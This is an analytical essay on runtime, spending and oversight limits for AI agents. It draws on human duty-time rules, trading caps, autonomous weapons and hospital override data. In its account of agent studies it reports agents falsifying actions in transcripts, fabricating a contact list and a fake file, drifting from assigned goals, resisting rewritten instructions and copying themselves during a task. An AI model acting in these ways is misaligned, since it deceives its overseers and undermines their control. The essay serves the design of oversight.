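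The public doesn't know how often anyone has used the weapons waiver. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), an official asked about reviews at a January 2023 briefing said he could not comment on individual weapons. Some secrecy about weapons is unavoidable, but the Pentagon could publish a yearly count of waivers without describing any of them, much as nuclear plants report how many work-hour waivers they use.

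### Changes in 2026

The same White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. It suggests that the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a newer version may have replaced the 2023 rules described here.

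The memorandum also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. An AI company that sold the military an agent with a usage cap would therefore probably have to let the military lift the cap. There is a good argument for this, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But it removes an outside check and leaves the military to enforce its own limits.

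Those limits work only if someone is watching, because a weapon that needs an operator's approval to continue needs an operator who is ready to respond. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The survey questioned officials working on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored once in use. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300.

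### The Red Cross proposal and the military objection

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants binding international rules instead of each country's own policy. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, on where forces may use them, and on the duration, area and scale of their use. It also wants people to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off.

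The argument for limiting duration and area is that a commander's knowledge goes out of date. She may be right that a valley contains only military vehicles when she launches the drone, but a farmer's truck could arrive ten minutes later. Suppose that each hour, an average of one civilian vehicle that the drone could mistake for its target appears in every 100 square kilometres. A drone that searches 50 square kilometres for half an hour will meet an average of 0.25 such vehicles. One that searches 200 square kilometres for two hours will meet four. Quadrupling both the area and the time multiplies the risk by 16, so limiting only one of them leaves much of the risk in place. Real traffic is less regular, but searching a larger area for longer still increases the risk.

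The military objection to such limits is mainly about speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without public disclosure. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", but relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

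The need for speed is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve each shot, since a ship under attack by 30 missiles may have only seconds to respond. It is a much weaker argument against limiting how long and over what area the weapons may fire. The ship's crew could authorise its defences to fire at anything that meets set criteria within ten kilometres for the next hour, and the software could then react at full speed.

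A better objection to time limits is that one may expire during an attack. If a ship's automated defences switched off then, the ship could be sunk. The crew can reduce this risk by renewing the authorisation well before it lapses, but a submarine drone that is out of contact for weeks can't receive a renewal. Its commander would have to choose between a long limit that protects civilians poorly and a short one that makes the drone useless. In open ocean with little civilian traffic, a long time limit combined with a tight limit on area might be acceptable.

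An adversary might also ignore the rules altogether, which is a reason for caution about any limit that would decide a battle. But many time and area limits would restrict commanders little, because they already have reasons to control where and when their weapons fire.

### Exposure, time and place

Trading limits mostly cap exposure, the amount a firm stands to lose, rather than run time. An algorithm with small positions can trade all day at little risk, while Knight Capital's router was dangerous within a second. Money is a convenient unit because it measures harm to the firm almost directly and software can total it before each order.

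Weapons limits can't work this way, because no commander should be allowed a set number of civilian deaths before the weapon stops. Limits on time and place work indirectly, by restricting how far the situation can change from the one the commander assessed, which can happen even if the weapon works perfectly.

Neither regime has an equivalent of a pilot's shorter night duty or a train crew's ten hours of rest, because machines do not get tired. If Knight had switched the eighth server off for ten hours and restarted it unchanged, the same orders would have triggered the same error. The EU's throttle therefore keeps a strategy off until a person re-enables it, and the drone in the valley needs new input from its operator.

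Trading limits are also easier for a machine to apply than limits on weapons. Software can compare an order directly with a €20 million limit, but somebody has to turn a commander's intentions into minutes and map coordinates before launch. Otherwise, the weapon's software has no limit on time or area to enforce.

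## Where duty-time rules do not fit AI agents

Limits on working hours are designed for a worker who tires, recovers with sleep, can say when she is unfit to continue, and can do only one person's work in an hour. AI agents differ in most of these respects, so a company that copies an eight-hour limit from a rule for human workers may be guarding against the wrong risk.

### Tired people and unchanged models

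*Modelling the Relationship between the Nature of Work Factors and Driving Performance*, a study of driver fatigue, summarises earlier research on how accident risk varies with the work schedule:

| Schedule | Compared with | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10-hour shift | 8-hour shift | 13% |
| 12-hour shift | 8-hour shift | 27% |
| Night shift | Morning shift | 30% |
| Fourth day shift in a row | First day shift | 17% |
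| Fourth night shift in a row | First night shift | 36% |

*Rostering in Air Traffic Control* traces the figure for day shifts to a review of five studies by Fischer, Lombardi, Folkard and colleagues. In separate work on fatigue, Spencer, Robertson and Folkard recommended at most six working days in a row, followed by at least two days off. Findings like these support the weekly and monthly limits that most duty-time rules for people add to the daily limit.

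The evidence is weaker than the exact percentages suggest. *Safety incidents associated with extended working hours* (Matre, Skogstad and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 22 studies, none of them randomised. People who worked more than 12 hours a day had 24% more accidents, injuries and near misses than those who worked eight or fewer, but there was no clear increase for working more than eight hours. An earlier analysis found that risk rises exponentially after the ninth hour, but Matre and colleagues say such conclusions relied largely on the same few studies, some of which lacked peer review or statistical analysis. They also rate the certainty of their own results as low. The danger is clearest for extreme shifts. In one of the included studies, medical interns were more than twice as likely to crash their cars after shifts of 24 hours or more as after shorter ones.

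Sleep explains much of the curve, whatever its exact shape, which is why duty rules pair each limit with a minimum rest. Rest would not help an agent, because the model itself normally stays the same throughout a run. But the context, which is the record of the work so far, grows. An agent could therefore become less reliable during a run, but for different reasons from a person.

### Ord's model and METR's time horizons

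METR measures how well agents handle long tasks by testing them on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and timing skilled people on most of those tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of how success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however much of the task it has already completed. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

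*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

where *h* is its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

The formula also predicts the horizon at other success rates. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives *t* ≈ 0.32*h*, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for this model, and METR's estimate was 15, which is close given how noisy the data are. A 99% success rate would require tasks about one seventieth as long as the 50% horizon, or less than a minute for this model.

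If the model is right, an agent seven hours into an eight-hour task is no more likely to fail in the last hour than it was in the first. Replacing it with a fresh copy would not make failure less likely. A limit would not prevent fatigue, but it could still be useful because more failures happen in eight hours than in one, and somebody should check for them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a five-hour horizon does not mean an agent can be left alone for five hours. The horizon measures how hard a task is. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a five-hour task in one hour. It might also spend five hours waiting for a database. METR counts a wrong or incomplete answer as a failure, but such an error is very different from deleting a customer's records.

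The horizons are also imprecise. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% figures don't independently confirm the 50% figures, because METR reads both off the same fitted curve. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It would need a much larger set of tasks to estimate a 99% horizon, so a company that wants its migration to succeed 99 times in 100 can't look up a safe length.

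METR's results suggest that an agent's success depends heavily on the particular task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The engineer would learn more from a trial run of the migration on a copy of the database than from its estimated length.

### Does the risk rise or fall during a task?

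In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord was persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. The curve has a parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. If agents do become less likely to fail as they go on, stopping one after eight hours and starting another would replace a safer agent with a riskier one.

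However, the same curve could appear even if no agent ever became safer during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 50% chance:

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% |

The hazard is constant within each task, but the average hazard across tasks falls by 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19% in the third. It appears to decline because successes on longer tasks come increasingly from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

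*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't distinguish these explanations and proposes using repeated runs instead. In the example, the chance of succeeding twice on the same one-hour task is 81% if the task is easy and 25% if it is hard, which averages 53%. This equals the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks, as it must if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first, so an agent would succeed on both one-hour runs more often than on one two-hour run.

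Zhao finds no evidence in METR's data that the hazard falls. For the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, it appears to rise. In the newer dataset, the rise holds for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test with runs from separate batches, but it disappears for all ten strong models when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed with people. Zhao also acknowledges that the rise could have another explanation, since a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. The data never include the same task at two lengths, so they can't rule this out, and for now they support neither a human-style fatigue curve nor its opposite.

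### Mistakes that stay in the record

Experiments that score each step reveal more about what happens during a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On each turn, a model looked up the number for a given word and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of the trials. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, reaching that point would have taken 69 turns.

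The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy on the 100th turn was lower than on the first even when the earlier answers were all correct, and it fell further as the share of errors grew. Larger models had the same problem. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by earlier errors, so the effect may matter less for newer agents.

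If anything in an agent resembles fatigue, it is a record full of mistakes, and removing the mistakes helps more than waiting. The type of material in the record may also matter. In tests reported in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), inserting blocks of text damaged a model's running count much more than its processing of the current item, even though the model wrote the count down and read it back at each step. Serval does not claim that the volume of text was responsible.

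Newer models still do worse on long sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for 3D scenes in which each event causes the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, as was that of Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra's score fell considerably less in Codex, so a model's limit may need to change with the software it runs in. These scores don't show that later steps were harder, because a constant chance of error at each step could also produce such a fall.

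Errors may not be spread evenly across a run either. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the strategy for solving long puzzles and found that their errors clustered on a few hard steps. In the migration, the trouble began at 01:00, when the new database started rejecting dates, which would have been difficult to handle at any hour of the run. A rule requiring the agent to ask for help after, say, 100 rejected records would have caught the problem better than a time limit.

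An agent can also carry out each step competently while pursuing the wrong goal. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) tested this over more than 100,000 tokens of context by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing goals. All the agents tended to drift from the original goal under some conditions, partly because they became more likely to copy patterns in their context as it grew longer.

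Later models resist this much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulated stock market, in which an agent had to maximise profit while messages pressed it to consider emissions instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed on its goal for 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. Thirty steps is short compared with a run of several days, however, and OpenAI's finding that its long-running models remembered their instructions less well suggests that the problem persists.

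### Many agents on one clock

A pilot who flies for eight hours provides eight hours of flying. A company that limits each agent to eight hours could still run one agent or a thousand. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agents cause one serious incident per 10,000 agent-hours and that incidents are independent. The chance of at least one incident in *n* agent-hours is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

For one agent working eight hours, *n* is 8 and the chance is about 0.08%. For 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the message board in OpenAI's July incident, *n* is 9,600 and the chance is about 62%. To bring the group's risk back to 0.08%, the company would have to stop every agent after 24 seconds.

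Replacing the agents at the end of a shift doesn't help. If the company swapped all 1,200 agents for fresh copies every eight hours, it would comply with the limit all day, but the chance of an incident within 24 hours would be about 94%.

The calculation assumes that agents fail independently, but copies of the same model probably don't. They share the same weaknesses and often the same instructions, passwords and servers. At the opposite extreme from independence, a single hidden cause makes all 1,200 agents fail together or not at all. The chance of any incident in eight hours is then only 0.08%, but an incident would involve all 1,200 agents at once. The average number of incidents is 0.96 whether the agents fail independently or together. A small company could probably survive one agent's mistake but not the same mistake made 1,200 times, so it should worry about shared causes even though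 they make incidents less frequent.

Copies of an agent can also increase risk by searching for solutions in parallel. Osogami points out that adding copies raises the chance that one finds an excellent solution, but also the chance that one finds a loophole and violates an important constraint. If the software then selects the highest-scoring result, it may select the one that violates the constraint.

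An hour isn't a fixed amount of work for an agent, either. A pilot will do about as much in an hour in 2027 as in 2026, but if the supplier doubles a model's speed, the agent can take twice as many actions within the same eight-hour limit. Counting actions, as Osogami proposes, avoids this problem.

Duty-time rules also fit poorly when an agent spends most of its time waiting. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a factory. It may wait two days for a manager to approve a price and three weeks for delivery, with short bursts of work in between. An eight-hour limit would be too short if it counted all elapsed time, and could last for months if it counted only working time. It would be better to limit the agent's orders or spending between reviews, and the number of days before someone checks that the parts are still needed.

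### Restarts that inherit the old run

Sleep relieves a pilot's fatigue without erasing her memory. An agent's mistakes are in the same record as its memory, so a restart tends to keep both or erase both.

Menon and colleagues tested this by letting GPT-4o-mini drift from the profit goal for 30 steps and then having newer models take over for ten more with its record in their context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted drift when they started from scratch, usually drifted further. Some other models recognised the correct goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Replacement models also inherit their predecessor's unfinished work, not just its notes. In a related test, models kept investments that GPT-4o-mini had bought for an earlier goal, even though their instructions required them to reinvest the whole budget.

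The experiment used simulated trading, at most ten runs per model and a full record of the earlier work. A short, accurate summary might have caused less drift. But an agent that has drifted could write a summary that omits the instruction its successor needs. A company can avoid this by giving the new agent the original instructions from a source that the old agent could not edit.

Changing the instructions may not be enough. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, the same model worked towards profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. If the engineer extends the migration on condition that the agent stops copying itself, she should enforce that condition in the software.

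Files can preserve a mistake even when no agent passes it on directly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes four agents organising an event in 2025 in a project called AI Village. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude model created an empty file with a plausible name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search. Restarting them would have done little good while the file and their stored memories remained.

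Some software is designed to make restarts change as little as possible. Under "durable execution", which Prakash describes, the system records the result of each step that affects the outside world. After a crash, it skips the completed steps and rebuilds the agent's state from the record, so the factory agent doesn't order the same parts twice. Such a restart shouldn't count as rest or reset a cumulative limit.

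An agent can often start with a nearly empty record if the work divides into separate pieces. METR doesn't count 1,000 unrelated one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, and most of the migration is similarly repetitive. The company could give each batch of 10,000 records to a new agent with the original instructions and have ordinary software check the result. But when an agent debugs a complicated system, each fix depends on what it has already tried, so a restart can lose important information, as can happen when one doctor hands a patient to another.

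### Self-assessment and consent

Duty-time rules for humans rely partly on workers to judge their own fitness. Pilots state that they are fit for duty, and nuclear workers can declare themselves too tired to continue.

Agents can misjudge how long they have worked. *Why can't agents tell the time?* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes an agent that had 90 minutes for a task and reported using about 50 after roughly four minutes. Another had two hours and stopped after 28 minutes. A third noted its start time from the computer's clock and reported its duration correctly. The developer suspects that the first agent added up estimates of how long each step would take a person. These are only three cases, and the remedy is easy. The developer wrote software that regularly inserts the real time into the agent's context.

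An agent's fitness to keep working is harder to judge than its hours, which any computer can count. The engineer could pause the migration agent, copy its context and ask the copy to state its instructions or solve a problem with a known answer. A nuclear supervisor can't do that with a tired worker. But some models in the trading experiment could identify the correct goal and still failed to follow it, so a correct answer isn't enough to show that the agent is fit. The engineer should also check a sample of the agent's recent actions, preferably with tools that the agent doesn't control.

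The agent's agreement to an extension adds almost no protection. A captain may refuse an extension and shares the risk by being on board the aircraft, whereas an agent has nothing comparable to lose and its training may favour finishing the task. If the agent reports a problem or asks to stop, the engineer should take that seriously, but the agent's willingness to continue is poor evidence that it should.

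### Relief, and protecting the worker

Duty-time rules for people allow exceptions partly because replacements are scarce. If a captain reaches her limit at a small airport, there may be no other captain within 500 kilometres. A company can usually start another AI agent within seconds, so it can rarely argue that a particular agent is irreplaceable. But the company may be short of computing capacity, or the agent's record may contain knowledge that would be slow to rebuild. These are reasons to save the record carefully, but only sometimes to extend the run.

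Limits on individual agents are also less effective because agents are easy to replace. When a driver reaches 11 hours, her employer has to pay a second driver to continue, which discourages it from taking on more freight than it can staff. Replacing an agent costs little more than the computing time the first agent would have used. A limit meant to reduce the total amount of unreviewed work therefore has to apply to the task or the company.

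Duty limits also protect workers. Residents who work fewer hours get more sleep, which is a good reason for a limit even when trials show no benefit to patients. The agent limits described so far do not depend on any claim that agents have interests, so they have to be justified by the harm to people they prevent or the money they save. A limit that does neither should be removed.

### What carries over from the human rules

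Cumulative limits work well for AI agents if they count agent-hours or actions and keep the same count for a task when agents restart. A limit of eight agent-hours would have stopped the migration at 01:43, because the single agent used three by 01:00 and the seven agents together used the other five in 43 minutes. The limit should use a rolling window, like the one for nuclear workers. Reid and colleagues also recommend caps on how many helpers can run at once, so that an agent can't multiply its working time without anyone noticing.

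Safe stops matter at least as much for agents as for trains. A train crew can see whether the whole train has stopped, but an agent's helpers may keep working after the agent itself has stopped. Reid and colleagues therefore advise passing a stop signal down to every helper and giving each one its own time limit in case the signal fails. In the migration, the software would have to stop all seven agents before anyone unlocked the old database, or one of them might still be changing records.

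Reporting exceptions should be easier than in aviation because software can keep most of the log, but a person still has to read it, and people get tired. If the migration team extends the limit on 20 nights out of 30, the company should either change the limit or find out why the work keeps overrunning.

### Duty limits for reviewers

Suppose a company lets each of its 1,200 agents run for eight hours before a person must review it. If a review takes ten minutes, the company needs 200 hours of reviewing in each eight-hour shift, or 25 people working without a break. Cutting the limit to four hours would double this to 50 people. With only 25 reviewers, each review could last only five minutes. A stricter limit on agents could therefore make oversight worse, much as shorter shifts for doctors may have led to more errors when each doctor had more patients.

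Reid and colleagues call this problem oversight saturation. Tired reviewers rubber-stamp requests, and people who see mostly good results come to trust the system and stop forming their own judgement. Over time they may also lose the skill to notice mistakes.

They propose reviewer capacity thresholds, which limit each reviewer's workload in a given period and vary with the level of risk. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how often they intervene. If the load exceeded the threshold, the system would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. The proposal gives no numbers, which is reasonable because checking a refund takes much less effort than checking changes to a power station's software.

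A company could measure how reviewers' accuracy changes over time by planting known errors among the requests, as Reid and colleagues also suggest. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 planted errors in their first two hours but only 11 of 20 in their sixth hour, the company would have good reason to limit them to fewer than six hours. The errors would have to be realistic, and the company would have to make sure that none of the planted actions could take effect.

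Letting software handle low-risk, reversible actions would leave people more time for the serious ones. Reid and colleagues also recommend reserving some decisions entirely for people, so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. Reviewers must also have the authority to stop an agent or undo its work, because careful reading achieves little if they can only approve.

The evidence on human fatigue applies to reviewers with little adjustment. They need breaks, a maximum shift and a limit on consecutive nights, and the time of day matters too. The migration's spending cap happened to expire at 02:00, which US pilot rules treat as a time when people are sleepiest, and the engineer on call had to make a difficult decision. The agent performs the same at any hour, so the company could schedule the agent's work to reach the first review at 10:00, when a rested person is at her desk.

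## Absolute limits or documented overrides

Even a rested engineer with a good log could extend a run that should stop. An absolute limit would take that decision away from her, while a documented override would let an accountable person extend the run if they record their reasons. The arguments for the two policies apply mostly to different parts of a run, so a company can use both.

### The case for absolute limits

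The argument for absolute limits has four premises: people judge worst under the pressure that makes them want an override, the agent may supply the reasons they rely on, stopping software usually does little harm, and exceptions tend to become routine. If all four are true, a company that lets nobody lift a limit avoids many bad decisions and loses very little.

An engineer who wants to override a limit usually has a deadline and an unfinished job, and strongly wants to believe that the last hour will go well. But she also knows more about the run than whoever chose the limit, perhaps months earlier. That person could not have known that only 5% of the records would remain when the time ran out. A defender of absolute limits can reply that knowing more doesn't prevent wishful thinking. That is true, but the engineer could tell what she knows to a manager who has less at stake. The pressure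 on her is therefore a good reason to have someone else decide whether to override the limit, but not to ban overrides.

Much of what the engineer knows about a run comes from the agent, which writes the summaries and explains its own repairs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) argues that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. In one experiment the paper cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. This can happen without the agent deceiving anyone, although METR did find falsified actions in some of the July transcripts.

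The company could instead rely on ordinary software, which can count and compare records without the agent's help, but it checks only what somebody thought to specify. Suppose the old database stores 3 April 2019 as 03/04/2019 and the agent converts it to 4 March. The new database accepts the date, so a test for rejected records misses the error. An absolute limit wouldn't catch it either, but it would end the run without relying on the agent's account of the run.

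Stopping an agent causes little disruption if the company can save its work and resume the next day, but a lot if the agent has locked a database that customers need. Shavit and colleagues add that shutting down even a malfunctioning agent could do more harm than good if it is helping in a life-threatening emergency. A company can reduce the disruption by planning for stops, for example by dividing the migration into batches that each leave both databases usable. Such planning works for most office tasks, but probably not for such an emergency.

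### How overrides become routine

Hospitals provide the most evidence that exceptions become routine. Their record systems normally show staff only the records their role requires. Many also have an emergency override, called "break the glass," that lets staff open other records immediately. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* explains that hospitals allow this because patient care has to come first.

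In a single month, staff at a group of hospitals in central Norway used exceptional access more than 295,000 times. They opened the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients this way, and 43% of the 12,258 users did so at least once. The normal permissions were probably too narrow for ordinary work, since emergencies are unlikely to explain so many uses. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined hospital access logs and concluded that exceptional access was too frequent and widespread to count as an exception.

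Doctors also override most warnings about drugs. When a doctor orders a drug that may be unsafe for a patient, the software shows an alert that she can usually dismiss. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46% to 96%. Doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020, or 92%, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). The most common recorded reason was "Will Monitor as Recommended", which doesn't show whether anyone did the monitoring.

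A high override rate doesn't prove misuse. In the 23 studies, reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may dismiss an alert but still order a heart test because of it. However, false alarms can lead people to dismiss every alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter.

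Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into the bloodstream at a set rate, have soft and hard limits. A clinician can override a soft limit by confirming the setting, but a hard limit forces her to change the setting, stop the infusion or leave the pump's safety software. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Clinicians overrode an average of 93% of soft-limit alerts. Hard limits produced about a quarter as many alerts as soft limits but accounted for 68% of the corrections that followed an alert.

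This comparison favors hard limits. The study appears to count every hard-limit alert as a correction, and its data can't show whether the original setting would have hurt anyone. Its authors also work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. Still, the soft limits changed few decisions, which should concern any company whose agents pause until someone clicks "continue".

Exceptions can become routine even when senior people have to approve them. US Navy crews need current certifications in areas such as seamanship and air warfare, but a risk-assessment procedure let commanders keep ships on patrol after certifications had lapsed. GAO, the federal audit office, reported that 37% of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017, more than five times the share in its May 2015 report. Navy Times (2017) reports that over two-thirds of the lapsed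 certifications had been expired for at least five months.

Two of the Japan-based destroyers, the USS Fitzgerald and the USS John S. McCain, had deadly collisions in 2017. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reports that the Fitzgerald lacked all ten of its warfare certifications and the McCain six of ten. The Navy objected to these findings, and expired certifications do not prove that poor training caused either collision. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) quotes GAO's finding that in 2015 the ships' schedules contained no dedicated training periods. According to CNN (2017), crews trained while under way or in the limited time between voyages. Exceptions kept accumulating because letting a ship sail with an expired certification met an immediate need but created no time for training, so the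 ship would soon need another exception.

Nuclear work-hour waivers, by contrast, fell to a few hundred a year under a rule that required two separate judgements and a written safety reason. Exceptions therefore don't always become routine, but they seem to when they are easy to grant or when nobody fixes the problem that made them necessary.

### The case for overrides

The case for documented overrides also has four premises: no limit can be written to fit every situation, stopping an agent midway through a task can do harm, people evade absolute limits or set them too high, and recorded exceptions show where a limit is wrong. If these premises hold, an accountable person should be able to lift a limit and explain why.

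Suppose the old database's disks start to fail just as the migration agent reaches its limit, and the agent is the fastest way to save the remaining records. The company could have written an exception for failing disks into the rule, but it would also need exceptions for floods, cyberattacks and emergencies it couldn't foresee, and someone would still have to judge whether one applied. Ghanem's point about specifications applies here. Software can check whether a run obeys a rule, but if the rule omits a case, only the people responsible for the rule can decide what it should have required.

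The harm of stopping midway is a weaker argument for allowing overrides, because stopping safely prevents much of that harm. A limit has to leave the agent enough time to stop safely, but this doesn't justify letting it finish the job.

Setting an absolute limit too high is a more serious problem. Suppose 98 of every 100 migrations take less than six hours, but the other two involve unusually large databases and take up to eleven. An absolute limit must be at least eleven hours to let every sound migration finish. A broken migration could then run five hours longer than under a six-hour limit that a manager can lift. The company could keep an absolute six-hour limit and accept two failures in 100, but the managers who choose the limit are often the ones who need those two migrations to finish.

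Evasion is harder to measure. In the infusion-pump data, clinicians ran 542,051 infusions outside the safety software, about 4% of the total, and neither kind of limit applied to them. At one hospital, the share was 27%. Some of these infusions were probably for drugs missing from the software's list, not attempts to avoid a limit. Better engineering can close the known ways around a cap, such as restarting the server that holds the count. But someone who has a good reason to continue and no permitted way to do so will look for other ways around it.

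Records of exceptions can reveal a badly chosen limit if they give specific reasons. Rostad and Edsberg found that informative reasons suggested how a hospital could meet the same needs without exceptions. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of automated medicine cabinets, reports that nurses who override the cabinets skip the pharmacist's check, sometimes just to avoid a queue. One study in the review suggests tying each override to a medical reason, which would help administrators find and fix the causes.

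However, records only help if someone reads them. Rostad and Edsberg also found that checking the log for misuse was infeasible because of its size and the stock reasons recorded in it. At one minute per entry, reading 295,000 entries would take about 30 people a month of full-time work.

Prompt review of a smaller number can work very well. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) studied 444 employees of a medical centre who had opened patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them the same night to say it had noticed, and only four (2%) did it again during the seven-month study. Of the 225 who got no email, 90 (40%) did. That difference is very large, though the paper reports choosing the recipients at random but calls the trial non-randomised, and one author works for a monitoring company.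 The employees were also breaking a rule, not using an authorised exception.

Overrides are easiest to justify when a run first reaches its limit, because a short extension might finish a sound job. Each additional extension takes the run further from what anyone planned, and the person approving it has more invested in a good outcome. A lower limit that people can lift once or twice, combined with a higher one that they can't lift at all, would account for both concerns.

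### Who could hold the power

Whoever extends a run should know what is happening in it, be independent of the deadline, have authority over the limit and bear some liability for the result. No candidate for this role meets all four conditions.

| Candidate | Knowledge of the run | Independence | Authority | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, here the engineer | High | Low | Over her own caps | Mainly her job |
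| Deployer's duty manager | Good if someone briefs him | Moderate | Over the company's caps | Mainly his job |
| Independent safety officer | Moderate | High | Only if the company grants it | Mainly the officer's job |
| Developer of the model | Knows the model better than the task | Mixed, since it may sell the usage | Over its own service | Depends on contract and law |
| Regulator | Low for a single run | High | Legal | Mostly political |
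| Another AI | Can read the whole log quickly | Low if it shares the agent's weaknesses | Whatever a person delegates | None |
| The agent itself | High, but it may be wrong | None | None | None |

The safety officer seems to be the most independent choice, but an officer who is blamed for accidents and not for unfinished work may refuse overrides too often. A regulator has a similar bias and could not respond to every company that needs an override at 04:00 because a migration is running slowly. Regulators are better suited to deciding exemptions for whole classes of work.

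Another AI would be fast and never sleepy, but it may miss the same errors that the agent makes. Ghanem expresses this with a standard result about software failures. For each item, let *b* be the chance that the agent makes an error and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. If the two fail independently on any given item, the share of items with an error that escapes is

mean(*b*) × mean(*t*) + cov(*b*, *t*),

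where the covariance is positive if the agent and checker struggle with the same items. Suppose half the records are easy and half are hard. The agent gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong, an average of 10%. The checker misses 4% of errors in easy records and 36% in hard ones, an average of 20%. Multiplying the averages suggests that 2% of all records will contain an undetected error. The true figure is 3.3%, because the checker is weakest where the agent makes most of its mistakes.

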